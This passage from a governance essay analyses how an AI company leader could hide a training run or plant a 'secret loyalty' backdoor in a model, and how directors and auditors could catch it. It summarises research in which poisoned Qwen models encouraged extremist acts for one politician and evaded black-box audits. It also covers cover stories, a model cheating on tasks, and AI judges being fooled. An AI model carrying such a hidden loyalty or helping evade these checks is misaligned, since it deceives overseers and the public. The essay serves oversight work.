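Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). A few weeks earlier, he had admitted in a blog post that his habit of avoiding conflict had caused OpenAI a lot of trouble. The company's lawyers argued that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. In 2024, OpenAI's chairman had responded to Toner by citing a law firm's review, which concluded that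 the directors had not dismissed Altman over product safety or the pace of development.

Murati testified that her complaints were mostly about management. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive because she feared the company would collapse without him.

Several people have sworn that Altman misled them, and Altman has sworn that he is honest, but no court has ruled on who is right. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the jury found after about two hours of deliberation that he had sued too late, so it never considered the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Bloomberg Law reports that the case is going to appeal.

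Altman's dismissal shows how hard it can be for directors to act on distrust. Staff threatened to leave in large numbers, Altman returned after five days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Neither the board's brief statement nor its later explanations identified a specific lie that employees could check. Directors who suspected a hidden run would be in a stronger position if they had chip records to show the staff.

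### Unreleased models that employees knew about

OpenAI's staff have generally known about its unreleased models. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. OpenAI said at the launch that its staff were already using the model for customer support, sales, programming and content moderation. More than 50 outside experts had also tested it.

The directors knew that GPT-4 existed but may not have understood it. An outside tester later said that, as far as he could tell, the board hadn't tried the model before its early release. A salesperson at OpenAI could therefore have had more experience with the company's most important model than some directors.

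Companies also have good reasons to talk about unreleased models. OpenAI did so with its olympiad results in 2025, and in October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model. Such results attract researchers and investors, but a company can't use them that way if it keeps the model secret.

These examples count against the idea that AI companies routinely hide models from their own staff, but they are weak evidence about deliberate attempts to hide one. We know about GPT-4 and the mathematics models because OpenAI chose to discuss them. An executive who wanted a model for private use wouldn't announce it or publish its results.

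### Tighter compartments since 2025

GPT-4 also dates from a time when OpenAI was smaller and more open internally. The tenting rules for o1 came later, and in July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security further after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. It had moved some of its technology onto computers cut off from other networks, installed fingerprint scanners at some doors, and blocked unapproved internet connections. All of these measures make sense as protection against spies.

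Routinely separating teams also makes it harder to recognise a project that somebody is hiding for other reasons. Zunger found Dragonfly suspicious partly because of how its managers separated the teams. He said that even on extremely confidential projects, Google normally allowed open discussion up to senior leaders. An engineer who joins a company where teams are always separated does not see that contrast.

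Her colleagues would also have less to search. Google employees traced Dragonfly because people outside the project could see its code and which staff were on its cost centre. If an AI company restricted both to project staff from the start, even a leaked project name might not help other employees learn more. The promised outside evaluators could have the same problem.

OpenAI's directors could probably have learned of the ChatGPT launch fairly easily by meeting employees regularly without the chief executive, since one employee asked a director about it anyway. Such meetings would be much less likely to expose a run that only four engineers knew about, because the directors could talk to hundreds of people without meeting one who had heard of it.

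## Cover stories tested against the records

If a director asked about 3,300 missing chips, the chief executive would probably offer an explanation. He could say that the chips were doing ordinary research, serving customers, evaluating a model or generating synthetic data. He could also call the job a failed run, cite a confidential contract, or decline to say more for security reasons. The table shows which record is most likely to contradict each explanation, who keeps that record, and whether its keeper would have a reason to compare it with the cluster's job list.

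| Explanation | Record that could contradict it | Who keeps it | Do they have a reason to compare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research | Research plans and written results | Research leads | Only if their own teams are short of chips |
| Serving customers | Customers' requests and bills | Finance and product staff | Yes, because they track the cost of each answer |
| Evaluation | Test scores for a named model | Evaluation team | Rarely, because they don't pay for the chips |
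| Synthetic data | The finished text, and a note of which model wrote it | Data team | Yes, if a product team is waiting for the text |
| A failed run | The model's errors during training, and later use of its files | Training and storage teams | Only if the failure was very expensive |
| A confidential contract | The signed contract and the customer's payments | Lawyers and finance staff | Yes, if the customer owes money |
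| Security | The list of people admitted to the project, and who approved it | Security staff | No, because their job is to keep others out |

### Asking for the results

A detector that recognises training couldn't disprove a cover story of research or a failed run, because both usually involve training. An investigator might learn more by asking to see what the job was supposed to produce.

The four engineers claim to be preparing text for next year's product. Running a model takes about two FLOP per weight for each word fragment, a third of what training takes. In 100 days on 3,300 H100s, a model with 405 billion weights would write nearly 2 trillion fragments at 5% of the chips' peak speed and about 12 trillion at 35%. The small training run would train on about 4 trillion. The engineers should have saved roughly enough text to train a model, and a product team should be expecting it.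 An honest project might keep much less because it would throw away poor drafts, but it would be hard to explain why the engineers had saved no text at all.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting models from tampering, recommends that companies record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data. The record is meant to help stop one model from passing hidden traits to another, but an investigator could also use it to check whether any model had written synthetic data.

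Evaluation is a worse cover for a run of this size. A test with 10,000 questions and answers of 10,000 fragments each takes 100 million fragments. Even at the slower speed, the engineers' chips could finish more than 17,000 such tests, and the evaluation team would have no scores for them. Evaluation is a better cover for the $560,000 retraining job, which would use the same computing as about 600 tests. A company that tests every version of its models might well run that many.

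Finance staff already watch the cost of serving customers, but the small run would have added only 0.7% to Anthropic's cost of revenue in the first half of 2026. A slight change in what customers asked for could raise it as much.

A failed run leaves a record of its failure. According to Banerjee and Aarne, developers routinely record a model's error on unseen text at each checkpoint. If the error fell steadily to the end, or people kept opening the final checkpoint for months, an investigator would have good reason to doubt that the run had failed. The directors would probably ask why the large run had failed, since its $0.8 billion cost is almost two-thirds of Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026, but few people would ask about a failed $16 million experiment.

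*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* mentions a related excuse, in which the company says it is holding back a new model until it understands why the model keeps cheating on its tasks. Companies sometimes delay models for such reasons, so a director would need someone independent to test the model.

If the chief executive cites a confidential contract, a customer should be paying for it. A director might not be allowed to know what a government agency is buying, but could still ask the finance staff whether any money had arrived. Someone at the agency would also know whether the contract existed, but might not be free to say.

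Unlike the other cover stories, security is a reason for not answering questions, so no record of the chips can contradict it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need. A director could still ask who approved the secrecy and how many people were on the project's list, since the answers would be of little use to a spy.

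Ordinary research is the hardest cover story to disprove. Researchers abandon many experiments without writing them up, so a missing report is weak evidence against it. But a scaling experiment normally compares several runs of different sizes, so a single 100-day run with no smaller ones would look odd. A research lead with permission to open the project could probably see this in a few minutes.

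### Nobody has all the records

In the invented scene, no single record looks wrong. The cluster engineers see a text-writing project on 3,300 chips but don't know how much text the product manager ordered, and she doesn't know how many chips the project is using. The finance staff see $16 million charged to a research budget large enough to cover it. The directors see a slide with one figure for all research computing. The mismatch would be obvious to anyone who compared the number of chips with the amount of text ordered.

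Companies usually separate these records for innocent reasons. Engineers may report to a technology chief, accountants to a finance chief and security staff to another executive. All of them answer to the chief executive, who is often the lowest-ranking person entitled to see all the records. If the chief executive is hiding the run, the person best placed to compare the records has the strongest reason not to. Internal auditors can report to the audit committee instead, but they may know more about payments than about training jobs, and the company may never have given them access to the cluster.

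Much of the technical work on verification deals with only part of this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for a computer operator to produce evidence of its activity that the operator can't tamper with. The proposal doesn't address which jobs should be allowed or cover computers that the operator fails to declare. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre separates verifying the amount of computing a developer declares from verifying that the developer has no undeclared runs. Inside a company, the machines are usually known and the job is on the list, but the company lacks a reliable record of who approved the job and what they thought it was.

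*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes shared measurements that could support agreements on AI. The first measurements would distinguish between training, inference and other computing. Later ones might identify which model a job used and whether it differed from an approved version. These would help a company's auditors more, because auditors already expect to find training.

### A change too small to notice

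All these checks become weaker as the job gets smaller, and a secret change to an approved model could be tiny. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made such changes to versions of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They trained each version to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. With everyone else, the model was supposed to act as a normal assistant.

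The training data consisted of 60,237 invented conversations. The model encouraged the user in some and refused in the others, either because the user wasn't extreme or because the act would help a different politician. When Lamerton and Roger tested the models on new conversations in which an extreme user considered an act that would help the favored politician, all three showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it at most 2.5% of the time when the user wasn't extreme and at most 1% of the time when the conversation was about another politician.

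Lamerton and Roger don't report how much computing this took. If each conversation was 2,000 tokens long, we estimate that training the largest model took under 100 H100-hours at 10% of peak performance, which would cost less than $200. The same training on a 405-billion-weight model would take about 1,100 H100-hours and cost $2,200. Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could do the larger run in less than four seconds. A hundred attempts at it would use less than half as much computing as the retraining job discussed earlier.

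A more useful loyalty would probably take more training. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to train a model to praise the politician whenever it saw a fixed phrase. The more complicated behaviour needed roughly sixty times as many. A loyalty that let a model judge for itself how to help a chief executive might need far more again, but it would have to need thousands of times more before chip use alone revealed it.

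Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty by questioning the models in five different ways. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured never succeeded, even when they knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. When they knew the name, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most methods did worse. An automated auditor with a full description brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of these conversations before any special training. They tested the models only from the outside, and they think examining the weights might work better.

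Checking the training data was more effective. Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty examples with ordinary conversations and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to rate how worrying 100 randomly chosen conversations were. When loyalty examples made up one in eight conversations, they accounted for five of the seven with the worst rating. When they made up one in 32, they accounted for only one of the three with the worst rating.

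These samples are very small, but they suggest the method could work on a larger scale. In each mixture, the monitor gave two innocent conversations the worst rating. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms, too many for anyone to read. But if even a third of the flagged conversations were real examples, a person who read twenty of them would almost certainly find one.

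The monitor had an easy task because encouraging political violence looks alarming. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose training examples got past an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked. They also suspect that companies worry more about outsiders than about their own staff, and so check post-training data less carefully than text from the internet.

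Auditors could improve their chances of finding a secret loyalty by starting with a list of people it might serve. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 high-priority candidates, including senior officials in several countries and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider would bring the list to between 500 and 2,000. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each name with each possible trigger, and give 20 automated audits as an example of what one combination might need. At that rate, 25 names and 50 triggers would take 25,000 audits. They think that searching even a moderately broad range of possibilities would take too much computing, though a company with a million chips could probably run these 25,000 audits. But the safety staff would need permission to test whether the model was loyal to their own chief executive.

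The person who adds a loyalty also has to get it into a model that other people use. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies sign each approved checkpoint, so that anyone can confirm that the deployed model is the same file. This would catch someone who swapped in a different model after approval, but not someone who added the loyalty beforehand. The essay on secretly loyal AIs points out that later training might remove a loyalty. A loyalty inserted in the ninth month of a year-long training process would have to survive three more months of other people's work.

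### When there are no colleagues to notice

A more fundamental objection is that AI might replace the people who keep the records. Employees expose more frauds than any other group, but they can't expose a run if AI agents wrote the code, restarted the job after failures and checked the logs. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the company could also use AI to profile its remaining staff and keep the most likely whistleblowers off sensitive projects.

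The essay on secretly loyal AIs replies that a person would still have to tell the AI researchers what to do, probably in ordinary language and specifically enough to be incriminating. A company could therefore monitor what its employees ask for, which is much easier than understanding everything a very capable AI does in response. But the author isn't confident that companies monitor this properly now, and worries most about leaders and foreign governments, partly because executives can bypass monitoring.

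Forethought wants AI systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties or get round security, and wants security measures that also work against senior executives. If the AI refused, the chief executive would have to find a person to help or change the AI first, which would also look suspicious. In one of Forethought's scenarios, this safeguard disappears because managers argue that additional ethical limits would reduce productivity, and the company ends up with an AI engineer that follows any legal instruction. Such an AI might help with a hidden run, because training a model on chips the company has already paid for may not clearly break the law.

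Another reply is that the chief executive has to use the model to gain anything from it, which requires chips and creates a record of requests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own AI, treats some people's privileged access to these systems as something to govern in its own right. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives an example of a stricter rule in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Under an agreement between governments, developers would need approval for a model before any use, including internal use.

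How much this helps depends on how the chief executive uses the model. Five people asking it for advice would need only a few servers, and their requests would be hard to find among those of thousands of colleagues. Thousands of AI workers running for months would take a noticeable share of the cluster. A secretly loyal model would have to serve the public or a government, so people outside the company would have a chance to test it.

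Tips would also remain possible as long as people repair the machines, pay the bills and wait for chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a verification method because it lets employees credibly confirm or deny what their employer claims. A project run entirely by AI has no employees who can do this. Directors could ask for the names of the people who worked on each large run, interview some of them, and look more closely at any run with no names.

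### What the remedies would catch

**Matching chip-hours to approved runs.** Auditors would compare the jobs on the cluster with a list of approved runs. Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could hold at most about 1,200 jobs of 1,000 chips or more at once, so a small team could check all of them. The comparison would catch the large run, and probably the small one if the auditors also asked for the promised results. To catch a run split into smaller jobs, the auditors would have to add up related jobs, as Seferis and Fist propose for cloud providers.

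The method would miss a secret change to an approved model that took 1,100 chip-hours, because the fleet could do about 26,000 jobs of that size every day. It would also fail if the chief executive could add entries to the approved list, since the hidden run would then be listed under its false name and the records would match the list.

**Two-person approval** would stop one person from starting a large job alone. But in the invented scene, the chief executive and any one of the engineers could approve the job together, so one approver has to come from outside the project and not depend on the chief executive for employment. Even an independent approver might believe the cover story and approve the job.

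A rule that required approval only for large jobs would miss a secret loyalty trained into a model by a small one. Banerjee and Aarne instead want several people to authorise any change to a training dataset and the deployment of any model. These rules would apply equally to a $2,200 job and a $0.8 billion one. A second person could then check the training data, but would still have to recognise what was wrong with it.

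Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing logs so that nobody, including the company's leaders, can change an entry once it is written. This would expose anyone who tried to delete the evidence later, as Volkswagen's employees did, and let investigators reconstruct a run years afterwards. But the logs would also preserve a false project name, so they are useful only if somebody compares them with other records.

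Banerjee and Aarne expect that a complete history, with the model's full state saved after every training step, would also take up too much storage. If the small run took a step every ten seconds, its checkpoints would fill about 4 million terabytes, 360 times as much as hourly ones.

MIRI's proposal avoids most of this problem for outside inspectors. The developer would calculate a short code from each checkpoint and give only the code to an independent body. Anyone who later obtained the checkpoint could confirm that it matched the code, but the code wouldn't reveal the checkpoint's contents. Such codes are typically 32 bytes long, so one for every hour of the small run would take up less than 80 kilobytes in total. The company would still have to keep the checkpoints, and it wouldn't submit codes for a run it was hiding.

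**Direct access for directors.** The directors could hire someone who reports only to them and can read the scheduler, storage and finance records without asking management. This person could compare the chip count with the product manager's order, which nobody else in the invented scene is likely to do. Direct access would also make it much harder for a chief executive to disable the other remedies. The person would probably miss a small change to an approved model unless the directors also paid for checks of the training data, and the directors would need someone who understood the answers.

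Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of their measures would slow down work, and they think this keeps companies from adopting them. Matching large jobs to a list should add little work, since researchers already have to name a project when they ask for thousands of chips. Requiring a second signature for every change to a training dataset would be far more annoying because researchers make such changes all the time, but it is also the measure most likely to catch a secret loyalty before anyone uses the model.
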